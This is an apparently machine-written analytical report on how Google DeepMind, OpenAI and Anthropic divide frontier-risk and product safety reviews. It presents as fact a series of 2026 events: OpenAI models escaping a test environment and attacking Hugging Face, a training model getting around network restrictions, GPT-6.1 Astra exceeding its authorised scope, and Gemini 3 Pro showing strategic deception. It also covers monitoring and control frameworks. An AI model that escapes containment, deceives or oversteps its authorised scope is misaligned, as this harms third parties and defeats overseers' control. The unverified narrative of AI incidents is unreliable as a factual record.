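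It is harder to establish which councils still operate. The Launch Review forum and the AGI Futures Council were active in February 2026, when Google described them. DeepMind's overview page still described the other two councils in the present tense in March. It gives King a more senior title than the April 2025 post does, so someone updated the page between those dates. Google left those two councils out of its February description of governance forums, but that may mean little because most of the passage is about launches.

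DeepMind's reorganisation in the summer of 2026 raises more doubt. Demis Hassabis stepped down as chief executive to become the laboratory's chair, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (5 August 2026). The new head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Pichai and Hassabis told staff that Kavukcuoglu would oversee Gemini models, frontier research and the Gemini app, but they didn't mention the councils.

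One executive therefore runs both the model and its best-known application, although Google reviews the two separately. The model's testers should now find it easier to get their findings to the app's designers. But the executive also has reason to want both to launch, which makes it more important to know who can overrule him.

Later that month Google prepared to move DeepMind's "AI responsibility" team, about 90 people, into its global affairs division, which handles lobbying and public policy. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* lists the team's work as including tests for nuclear, biological and chemical risks and studies of chatbots' psychological effects. The same team was therefore examining both frontier risks and harms that everyday products can cause, which is an unusually close integration of the two. Staff told managers that the move would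 weaken their independence and leave them knowing less about what the Gemini teams were building, according to Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026). Both accounts rely on the same Wall Street Journal story, which drew on an internal email, so they don't corroborate each other.

The move reverses some of what Google did in April 2024. Google announced in *Building for our AI future* that it was moving Responsible AI teams from its research division to DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". It had recently moved other responsibility teams into central trust and safety. Distance from a model's developers can help reviewers stay independent, so the 2026 move isn't necessarily wrong. But a lobbying division has its own reasons to prefer reassuring findings, so it is an odd place to seek that independence. The staff's worry about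 access is also hard to dismiss, because Google justified the 2024 transfer by citing closeness to the developers.

### What the Frontier Safety Framework requires

DeepMind tests for catastrophic dangers under its Frontier Safety Framework, first published in May 2024 and now at version 3.1 (Google DeepMind, *Frontier Safety Framework*, 2026). DeepMind calls its capability thresholds critical capability levels. To set one, staff identify the main ways a model could cause severe harm, then the minimum abilities it would need to do so. Version 3.1 added tracked capability levels in two areas, for harm that is "significant" but not severe.

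| Danger | Critical level | Tracked level |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Gives similar help, with a material risk of attacks causing significant harm |
| Cyberattacks | Helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm at severe scale | None |
| Harmful manipulation (exploratory) | Changes beliefs and behaviour enough in high-stakes settings to add expected harm at severe scale | None |
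| AI research and misalignment (a model acting against its developers' intentions) | Has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past, or can replace any Google team working on AI capabilities at similar cost | Is aware enough of its situation, and stealthy enough, that Google can't rule out its significantly undermining human control |

Before DeepMind first releases a new frontier model outside Google, it runs "early warning evaluations." Staff give the model tools and extra computing power to bring out its full ability. Each critical level has an alert threshold set slightly below it, so the tests trigger an alert before a model reaches it. An alert leads to closer analysis and a response plan, usually with more safeguards.

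If a model reaches a tracked or critical level, staff assess the risk that remains with safeguards in place. A critical level also requires a safety case, a reasoned argument that the severe risks are now acceptable. DeepMind can skip the full capability assessment for a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers, if the responsible decision-maker accepts the remaining risk.

A later version of the same model gets a new assessment only if its abilities have meaningfully improved and DeepMind believes the improvement could undermine DeepMind's earlier reasons for accepting the risk. A memory feature in the Gemini app would probably not trigger a new assessment, so the application reviewers would have to catch any problem.

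Google's thresholds leave more room for judgement than OpenAI's because DeepMind gives no figures for "severe" or "significant" harm. Its two weapons levels differ only in which of those words describes the harm.

DeepMind may also consider rival models. If another company already offers an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, DeepMind can treat that as evidence that its own release adds little risk. This reasoning is sound for a single release, since a criminal could use the rival model instead. But if every company reasoned this way, the least careful one would set the safety standard for the rest.

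Google DeepMind writes that the framework "complements" Google's other AI responsibility and safety practices, which cover other risks. A model that reaches none of the levels is acceptable for release under the framework, although reviewers elsewhere at Google can still require stricter safeguards. The framework gives no procedure for a worrying result that falls short of a threshold. Microsoft, by comparison, commits in its framework to giving product teams a note of the remaining risks.

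The governance section that DeepMind added in version 3.1 is three sentences long. In it, DeepMind says that it has defined responsibilities at every level and that legal, compliance and safety reviews have escalation procedures. The most important decision is whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and DeepMind assigns it only to "the appropriate governance function". This is most likely the Launch Review forum, which approves model releases, but DeepMind doesn't name the forum in the framework.

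*Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a member of the research organisation GovAI writing in a personal capacity, makes the same complaint. The author wanted to know who can block a deployment and what happens when internal teams disagree, but still considered version 3.1 a meaningful improvement because the tracked levels prompt action before a risk becomes severe. The author also tentatively welcomed Google's apparent decision not to follow OpenAI and Anthropic in writing a separate framework for legal compliance. One framework is easier to keep consistent than two, though this helps less when the part about decisions is so short.

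### Gemini 3 Pro in two documents

In November 2025, Google released Gemini 3 Pro and two safety documents. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) mainly covers harmful content, including child sexual abuse material, hate speech, dangerous instructions and medical advice that contradicts the scientific consensus. Staff ran automated tests throughout training, and specialists outside the development team tried to make the model misbehave.

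In the automated text test, the new model's rate of content policy violations appears to be 10.4 percentage points lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Results were 3.1 points worse for prompts with images and almost unchanged across languages. Staff checked the flagged answers and judged the overwhelming majority to be false alarms or "not egregious".

These figures show only the change from one model to the next. Without a starting rate, a reader can't tell whether Gemini 3 Pro breaks the rules in one hostile conversation in ten or one in ten thousand. Google DeepMind also reports that the model met "required launch thresholds" for child safety, but doesn't say what they are. Because these thresholds are required for launch, a traditional trust-and-safety concern can hold back a whole model.

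Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) gives much more detail about methods. The cyber tests came closest to a critical level. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard challenges, compared with 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models. DeepMind counted a challenge as solved if one of many attempts succeeded. In two cases the model found an unintended shortcut, but experts gave it credit because they thought it could probably have solved them without the shortcut. Its score put the model over the alert threshold. DeepMind then tested it on 13 harder challenges that simulate complete attacks, and it finished none. Experts concluded that it hadn't reached the critical level.

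That conclusion seems reasonable, and DeepMind was right to prepare harder tests before the old ones stopped being useful. But the decision relied on preliminary results from a new benchmark that DeepMind had published few details about.

The weapons result is harder to interpret. DeepMind at first couldn't rule out that an earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, had reached the critical level, though further analysis convinced staff that it hadn't. Gemini 3 Pro didn't even reach the alert threshold, but between the two models DeepMind had revised its framework to put more weight on expected real-world harm and less on capability alone. Experts found that Gemini 3 Pro's answers mostly saved time and lacked the detail an attacker would need. Still, an outsider can't tell how much of the improved rating came from the model and how much from the revised framework. DeepMind also ran the full set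 of weapons tests on a "similar earlier version" and only limited checks on the released one.

The most revealing result for the division of labour came from outside testers, who found that Gemini 3 Pro had "a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances". DeepMind's experts agreed that this could affect users in rare situations when the model works as an agent, but they judged severe harm very unlikely because the model was poor at stealth and at understanding its own situation.

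The experts were probably right under the framework's terms. But an agent that misleads a customer about what it has done can cause plenty of trouble without threatening human control, and that is a problem for product reviewers. Google DeepMind doesn't name a team that took on the finding or describe a change to any product. Someone at Google may well have passed it to the teams building agents, but there is no public record of this. The model card lists jailbreaks and worse behaviour in long conversations as the main risks and doesn't mention deception, so a developer who read only the card and not the frontier report would have missed the finding.

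Neither document covers the application reviews. Google offered the same model through the Gemini app, AI Mode in Search, its coding tool Antigravity and several services for developers. A teenager using the app is in a very different position from a programmer using Antigravity. Neither document contains a comparison of how well the model serves different groups of people, or a measurement of emotional dependence over weeks of use. Google later claimed that Gemini 3 had become less sycophantic (less prone to flatter or agree with users regardless of the facts), but the model card has no figure for this. DeepMind mentions "Ethics & Safety Reviews" before release but does not say what the reviewers found, who they were, or whether they attached conditions.

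### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the timing of reports

Google had published less about the previous generation, and published it later. In 2025, critics complained that people were already using Gemini 2.5 Pro while its safety documentation was late or lacked detail. In Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), updated on 9 May, the company said it would publish one detailed technical report for each family of models, and that the next would follow once the 2.5 series was "generally available".

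This schedule has some justification, because developers keep changing a model during a preview and a long report may describe a version that no longer exists. That justification weakens as more people gain access, since a preview model can do harm just as a finished one can. Google also decides when a preview ends, and therefore how long the public waits for the report.

The delay mattered more for Gemini 2.5 Pro than for most models because, as Google DeepMind later noted, it was one of the first two Gemini models to reach the alert threshold for cyberattacks. Outside experts would have wanted to examine the evidence while use of the model was spreading, when their objections could still have affected its safeguards.

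Google's timing was much better with Gemini 3 Pro, but the level of detail still varies between releases. *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, a commentary on the next model, objected that Google had run the frontier tests but published only a quick summary of the results. Version 3.1 of the framework wouldn't prevent this. It requires DeepMind to assess a new frontier model before its first general release, but sets no deadline for publishing the results. Its main disclosure commitment concerns governments. DeepMind "aims" to inform the appropriate authorities if a model reaches a critical level and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety.

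## How has OpenAI divided and reorganised its safety reviews?

OpenAI has explained publicly, and more clearly than Google, who approves a potentially dangerous model. Under its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, an internal group makes a recommendation, company leadership decides, and the board oversees the decision and can reverse it. This process covers only the most severe dangers, and OpenAI handles other harms through rules for how its models behave, rules for customers, and investigations of misuse. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI reorganised the staff who assess severe dangers, as its models were reaching the framework's highest danger level.

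### Who decides under the Preparedness Framework

OpenAI closely tracks only risks that meet its five criteria, including a very high bar for severity. Three kinds of capability met all five in 2025, and OpenAI set two thresholds for each. A model at the "High" threshold significantly increases an existing danger, while one at "Critical" could create an unprecedented one.

| Capability | High | What a High rating requires | Critical |
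|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives meaningful help to someone with basic training who wants to create a known threat | Tighter security, and safeguards against misuse before outside release | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can produce a biological threat from start to finish when connected to the right equipment |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automates the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Tighter security, safeguards against misuse for outside release, and safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal use | Finds and exploits unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems, or carries out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal |
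| AI self-improvement | Helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a strong mid-career engineer would | Tighter security | Fully automates AI research, for instance by sustaining progress at five times the 2024 pace for several months |

A model rated High must have adequate safeguards before release. A model rated Critical also needs them during development, and OpenAI says it will halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

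The criteria exclude some very large dangers. In 2025, OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of "research categories", partly because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. The list also includes long-range autonomy, the ability to take a long series of actions without human direction. OpenAI still studies these capabilities and gives the results to its Safety Advisory Group, but it has set no threshold at which they would hold back a release.

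The review starts with automated tests. Staff run them on a version of the model that almost never refuses, because an attacker might find a way around refusals. They compile the results in a Capabilities Report, which goes to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of OpenAI. After reading the report, the group can conclude that the model has or hasn't crossed a threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or tests by outside experts.

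If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways the harm could happen and the measures that should prevent each one. The group can then recommend release, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose changes. It is supposed to keep its demands as targeted and non-disruptive as possible.

OpenAI's chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision. Leadership can decide without the group's participation, and OpenAI says explicitly that the group cannot "filibuster". Leadership also appoints the chair and the members, who serve one-year terms, so a member who objects too often may not be reappointed. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can overrule leadership. The board is therefore the only real check on a chief executive who wants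 to ignore the group's advice, but it depends heavily on what management tells it.

The framework is stricter than Google's about how to respond when a rival releases a dangerous model with weak safeguards. OpenAI may lower its own requirements only if doing so doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. If every company followed that rule, the least careful one would have less influence over the rest.

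### What the other rules cover

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. It ranks instructions from OpenAI, developers and users by authority. Nobody outside OpenAI can override the spec's hard rules, such as the ban on helping to make a bomb, but users can change defaults such as tone. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), any employee may propose a change, and a group from across the company approves the final text.

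This is a sensible way to write rules that affect research, products and legal risk, but it is much less clear who acts when a model breaks them. OpenAI writes the Spec to describe behaviour up to about three months ahead of its current models, so it expects some gap between the text and any model it releases. It has published tests to measure that gap, but its account of the Spec doesn't give a score that a model must reach before release. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the document around five values, including honesty and harm minimisation. It said then that current models did not yet fully reflect the new version, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

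Usage policies govern people's conduct rather than the model's. OpenAI's misuse investigators look for customers who break the policies, for example by running covert influence campaigns. One hazard can fall under all of these rules. Persuasion has done so since OpenAI dropped it from its Preparedness Framework, according to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025).

It is harder to tell who reviews product features. OpenAI says that the Spec describes the model, not the whole product, and lists memory among the features that matter to safety but lie outside the Spec, so the Spec wouldn't directly cover the invented assistant's memory. OpenAI says it studies emotional well-being and bias, two central subjects of responsible-AI review. But neither the framework nor OpenAI's account of the Spec contains a counterpart to Microsoft's Impact Assessment, which a team must complete whether or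 not anyone suspects a problem. OpenAI may well review such features before launch, but these documents don't assign that review to anyone.

For legal purposes there is also the Frontier Governance Framework, and OpenAI acknowledges that the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently.

### The wording dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, became the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. Critics said OpenAI had released it without the safeguards against misalignment that the rating required. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, which it said the model had not demonstrated. Nolan (2026) reported both positions in July in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…*.

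The phrase "in conjunction with" appears in the framework's column describing the danger. OpenAI explains there that a model with both cyber skill and long-range autonomy could get around the company's monitoring, and so compromise its ability to manage every other risk. The next column lists what a High rating requires, including safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal use, and doesn't mention autonomy, so on a plain reading the critics were right.

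OpenAI's reading has some merit, though. If the danger arises only when a model can act alone for long periods, it makes some sense to require the safeguard only for such models. OpenAI also calls the entries in that column "guidelines".

The two readings probably differed less in practice than they seem to. The framework lets OpenAI argue in a Safeguards Report that a model is safe because it can't act autonomously. So even on the critics' reading, OpenAI could have complied by testing the model's autonomy and submitting written evidence to the Safety Advisory Group. On OpenAI's reading, staff could decide that the model lacked autonomy and that no report on misalignment was due, without having to make that case to reviewers.

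Using autonomy as the trigger is also a problem. OpenAI had put long-range autonomy on its research list because the threat models weren't mature enough for close tracking, yet it was now relying on its judgement of that capability to decide that a safeguard was unnecessary.

A similar argument began in July, after OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Several safety advocates told Nolan that the models seemed to have reached Critical. One of them, the founder of a watchdog group called the Midas Project, acknowledged that the words "of all severity levels" left room for doubt, because the flaws used in the attack might not have been severe enough. OpenAI didn't answer the question directly. In September, it gave its first Critical rating to Astra, a model that wasn't involved in the attack.

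### Did OpenAI disband the Preparedness team?

OpenAI has repeatedly reorganised the staff who work on severe dangers. It dissolved its Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI much more capable than people, and then its AGI Readiness team, which examined whether the company and the world were prepared for such systems. Jan Leike, who had led Superalignment, left in 2024 and accused OpenAI of neglecting safety in favour of "shiny products".

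A third team, Preparedness, assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. In July 2026 OpenAI moved its safety work back into its research organisation, and its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left. The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of the month. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), which was based on that report, later added a denial from an OpenAI spokesperson: "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson said that research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the new head of safety.

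The Financial Times and OpenAI agree that senior staff are now responsible for specific areas, such as cyber and biological risk. The Financial Times reported that these people work within existing teams, which is consistent with OpenAI's statement. The Next Web also reported that Dylan Scandinaro, who had run Preparedness for about five months, was staying to work on AI that improves itself.

The two accounts differ on whether a Preparedness team still exists. Both could be roughly true if OpenAI kept the team's name while its members worked in different groups. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report when The Next Web added the denial. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* repeats the dissolution as fact but adds no new evidence.

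Joined review depends more on whether someone combines the subject leads' findings. The leads all report to Jain, but OpenAI hasn't said whether she has staff whose job is to look across the subjects. Someone needs to do this because the dangers interact. According to the framework, a model with strong cyber skills could defeat the monitoring that other safeguards depend on, so a finding by the cyber lead might change what the biology lead can safely assume.

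The framework makes the Safety Advisory Group responsible for the assessment and leadership responsible for the final decision. Its section on decisions doesn't mention a Preparedness team, so The Next Web overstated the team's formal power when it wrote that, under the old structure, a named team "owned" the decision that a model had reached a critical threshold. Breaking up the team wouldn't have removed anyone's veto, but it could have weakened the evidence the group received.

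OpenAI's reorganisation could also have improved its safety reviews. The Next Web pointed out that people in a central team can be too far from the engineers and their warnings may go unread. That same summer, Google was preparing to move its responsibility staff away from Gemini's developers, so the two companies were reorganising in opposite directions.

### Astra and the two kinds of danger

OpenAI concluded on 7 August that Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and confirmed it on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). In one test, experts asked Astra to attack a well-defended browser. Astra found previously unknown flaws and combined them into an attack that could run commands on a computer when the browser opened a single file.

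OpenAI then had to show that it had controlled two dangers, both during development and before release. Criminals might use Astra to attack important systems, or Astra might do something harmful that nobody had asked for. Trust-and-safety teams traditionally deal with criminal misuse of products, while alignment researchers study models that exceed their instructions. OpenAI assessed Astra for both dangers before release.

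It reported these results, with GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, for comparison:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refused forbidden cyber requests that used jailbreaks | 59% | 91.5% |
| Tried to attack surrounding systems instead of solving a very hard task | 56% of tests | None |

These are large improvements, but they come from OpenAI's own tests. Astra still failed to refuse 8.5% of the jailbreak requests, so OpenAI also needs filters and monitoring. The second test used a simulated environment designed around the Hugging Face attack. In its post, OpenAI doesn't say how many times it ran the test, and a model that behaves well in one familiar scenario may still misbehave in another.

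Some of Astra's safeguards also depend on judgements about customers. OpenAI makes the model refuse a wider range of cyber requests from accounts it considers risky, and it monitors high-risk users more broadly. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced cyber work. If OpenAI misjudges a customer, part of its protection against a catastrophic attack fails, so frontier-risk reviewers need to know how well trust-and-safety staff identify bad actors. This is one of the clearest practical links between the two functions at any of the four companies.

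OpenAI had prepared its safeguards better than its rules. In 2025 it wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, yet it rated Astra Critical under the 2025 thresholds. The framework also called for a halt until OpenAI had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August, but smaller-scale work on Astra continued under stricter controls. This may have complied with the framework, because until September OpenAI said only that Astra "may" have reached the threshold. Compliance would have been easier to judge if OpenAI had added the Critical standard to the framework before it needed one.

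### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release a later version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026. In September it shelved the release because the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI later cited the model as one it had held back when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. It didn't say who made the decision or which rule they applied.

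The Preparedness Framework is the most likely route. A successor to Astra would probably be at least as good at cyberattacks, and if it ignored its limits, it could cause severe harm even if no criminal was using it. That would give the Safety Advisory Group good reason to find the safeguards inadequate. But leadership could also have decided for more ordinary reasons, without relying on a capability threshold. A business doesn't want an agent that changes files without permission, and the Model Spec tells models to control the side effects of their work.

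Either way, a company with strong commercial reasons to go ahead stopped a planned release because of a finding about behaviour. Google kept offering Gemini 3 Pro even though outside testers had found strategic deception. The cases aren't equivalent, since Astra was far more dangerous in cyber tests, but the GPT-6.1 decision is better evidence that a problem relevant to both everyday products and catastrophic risk can delay a launch.

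A decision not to deploy a model is weaker evidence that the reviews themselves are joined. Product staff, misuse investigators and frontier reviewers may have examined the result together, or one senior person may have read a worrying report and decided against release. OpenAI's framework commits it to publishing results for major deployments, but not for models it never deploys, so the public learns least about cases in which reviews led OpenAI to withhold a model.

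The case also shows why a new version needs its own behavioural tests. OpenAI had called the original Astra its most aligned model to date. Under the 2025 framework, a new frontier model gets a full review before outside release, but an incremental update gets one only if its capabilities have increased unexpectedly. OpenAI would presumably have treated GPT-6.1 as a new frontier model, but if it had classed the model as a minor update with similar abilities, the rule wouldn't have required a full review, even though the problem was the model's behaviour.

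### The unfinished rewrite

In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), OpenAI promised to "evolve" the framework to bring together monitoring, alignment and security across training and deployment. Axios described this as a rewrite in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. The Next Web reported that outside organisations would take part.

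*Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a related OpenAI document, was in progress by late September. It argued that staff should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally this would be a full safety case, though OpenAI called that an aspiration and admitted that AI developers can't yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

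There is no clear sign that OpenAI had published the rewritten Preparedness Framework by 18 November, when it described its new practices in another post. The 2025 version therefore seems to remain in force alongside these stricter practices.

The November post is less clear than the 2025 text about who is responsible for decisions. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves to its next stage, but says that the review's conclusions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group. In 2025 the group had to review every deployment that the framework covered. Read literally, "may" lets someone else decide whether the group sees a case. However, OpenAI could have chosen the word because the post covers many smaller decisions during research that the group never had to examine. The board committee still has oversight, and OpenAI now specifies that the committee belongs to the board of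 the OpenAI Foundation.

OpenAI is much clearer about who can stop work in an emergency. When its monitoring detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, an alert goes to the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. After a model in training got around network restrictions on 20 September, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

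A lawsuit now challenges whether OpenAI followed its own rules before the summer. California's attorney general sued the company on 16 November, and the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that it failed to comply with its internal policies and kept running tests despite evidence that its safeguards were insufficient. No court has yet tested these allegations. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI said that the suit singled it out over a challenge that every major laboratory had identified. That reply doesn't address the claim about internal policies.

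OpenAI also announced that week that it would give four outside organisations access to its systems. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their assignments:

- Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run.
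- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests.
- Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September that outside evaluators would get "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said the actual arrangements fell well short of this. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), she said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before speaking substantively with an employee who isn't on an approved list. OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

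The restrictions on conversation matter most for questions about how the reviews work in practice. An assessor can measure a model's behaviour from data and code, but would probably need to talk to staff to learn whether the cyber lead's warnings reach the product team, or whether leadership has ever overruled the Safety Advisory Group. None of the four assignments, as ITPro describes them, covers either question.

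## How does Anthropic separate its catastrophic-risk policy from its usage rules?

Anthropic addresses catastrophic risks from its Claude models in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a frontier safety framework consisting of promises about the company's own conduct. Its separate Usage Policy consists mostly of rules for how customers may use the models. The two overlap in practice because Anthropic's defences against biological weapons depend partly on catching customers who break the usage rules.

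### What the Responsible Scaling Policy covers

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. The latest version found, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on 8 July. It covers only the most severe potential harms, such as threats to human existence or to the stability of global systems. Anthropic writes that "our Usage Policy and societal impacts research address other concerns" and that it wants to keep the RSP focused on the catastrophic risks it prioritizes. Where laws require more, it addresses those requirements in separate compliance documents. Anthropic gave the same explanation in February, in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026).

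The current version has four capability thresholds:

| Threshold | What would cross it | Anthropic's main plans |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons | A model significantly helps people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use them | Keep or strengthen existing filters, access controls and security |
| Novel chemical or biological weapons | A model replaces the scarce experts whom a well-funded team would need to cause harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse | Extend those protections to more uses, and advise policymakers on early detection |
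| Misalignment in high-stakes settings | A widely trusted model could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely | Report on models' abilities, behaviour and monitoring |
| Automated AI research | Models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or AI progress doubles in pace, probably because of automation | Ambitious security projects, logs of all critical development work, alignment tests and externally reviewed reports |

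Anthropic's catastrophic-risk policy sets no threshold for cyberattacks, although Microsoft, Google and OpenAI each set one. The policy also no longer sets thresholds for nuclear and radiological weapons. In August 2025, Anthropic listed thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons on its Transparency Hub, where it describes its voluntary commitments.

The research threshold has been the hardest to define. "Double the pace" means as much progress in one year as Anthropic would otherwise expect in two. If a normal year brought three times the computing power and three times the efficiency, the combined gain would be ninefold, and a year at double pace would have to bring the 81-fold gain of two such years. Anthropic has reworded the threshold twice since February. In July it decided that AI tools would not meet the threshold if they only offset a slowdown elsewhere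 and overall progress stayed steady.

According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the RSP originally committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026, arguing that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace.

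Anthropic now makes two promises to delay a model that crosses the research threshold. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every relevant competitor has good protections, it will wait until its own are at least as good. Anthropic says it may pause in other circumstances, but it doesn't promise to. Neither promise covers the most likely situation, in which some competitors are close behind and at least one of them has weak protections.

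### Who approves the risks, and who hears about a breach

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers every publicly available model, plus any internal model that could pose significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than the models in earlier reports. Staff explain how a catastrophe might happen, what their tests found and how much risk remains after safeguards. They must also say whether the benefits justify that risk.

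Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is closer to a long argument than a checklist. Its chapter on misalignment rests on eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The chapter also includes Claude's review of the assessment, though a review by Anthropic's own model can hardly count as independent.

Subject experts draft the report and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the RSP, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether the plans that depend on it can go ahead. After approving the report, they notify the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of Anthropic's directors.

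The board approves changes to the RSP in consultation with the Trust. The board and the Trust must approve a report themselves only when the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose. Requiring their approval here is sensible because "our rivals are doing it anyway" is an easy argument to abuse. Google's framework lets staff weigh a similar argument but doesn't name anyone who must approve it.

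The officer has a lot of power for one person. He or she approves relevant deployment decisions, reviews major contracts, oversees resources, interprets the policy and receives reports that Anthropic has broken it. Anthropic partly offsets this through its rules on reporting breaches:

- Staff may report anonymously, and may choose an executive who doesn't report to the officer.
- If the complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member.
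- The company must investigate promptly, record what it finds and protect the employee from retaliation.
- The board gets quarterly updates on all reports, and prompt notice of any confirmed breach that involves a material safety risk.

Roughly once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside check of whether it followed the RSP's main procedures. The check doesn't cover whether Anthropic's decisions were good.

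A little evidence shows these procedures in use, but it comes from Anthropic itself. In October 2024, the company admitted on its page about the policy that it had completed one set of evaluations three days late. Some tests had also left out basic methods for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it make several attempts. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk and extended the testing interval from three months to six. It is encouraging that the company tracked the deadline, but the longer interval also made the rule easier to meet.

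METR has since disagreed with Anthropic about a more important judgement. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR had seen a private version of the report and extensive other data, so its review is better evidence than a reading of the published version could provide. Anthropic could redact non-public information from the review, but METR could disclose any redactions.

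On 10 November 2026, five days after METR published, Anthropic told investors that it had met the research threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, doesn't treat that model as having met the threshold. Both statements can be true because the threshold covers progress that Anthropic expects as well as progress it has observed.

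Anthropic's promises to delay, and its duty to get outside review of a heavily redacted Risk Report, apply to a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the research threshold. If the company as a whole has crossed that threshold but no particular model has, it isn't obvious when these commitments take effect. Under the RSP, the Responsible Scaling Officer settles questions of interpretation.

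### The Usage Policy and the Safeguards team

Anthropic revised its Usage Policy in October 2026 for the first time in more than a year, according to Protos' *Anthropic bans users from bullying Claude*. The new version took effect on 12 November and bans sustained and needless cruelty towards Anthropic's models. The company enforces this ban mainly by letting Claude end the conversation. Hindustan Times' *AI has feelings?* describes a more consequential change for business customers. In high-risk health, legal and financial work, a person must have the authority to review and change Claude's recommendations.

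These rules limit what customers do, and customers do much of the work of following them. A hospital that uses Claude, for example, must find someone to check Claude's advice. The policy only partly addresses harms outside the RSP, because it does little for someone like the lonely user in the invented memory case, who breaks no rule. Anthropic says it studies discrimination and the emotional effects of AI. Such societal-impacts research could reveal that kind of harm, but someone would have to act on the findings to protect users.

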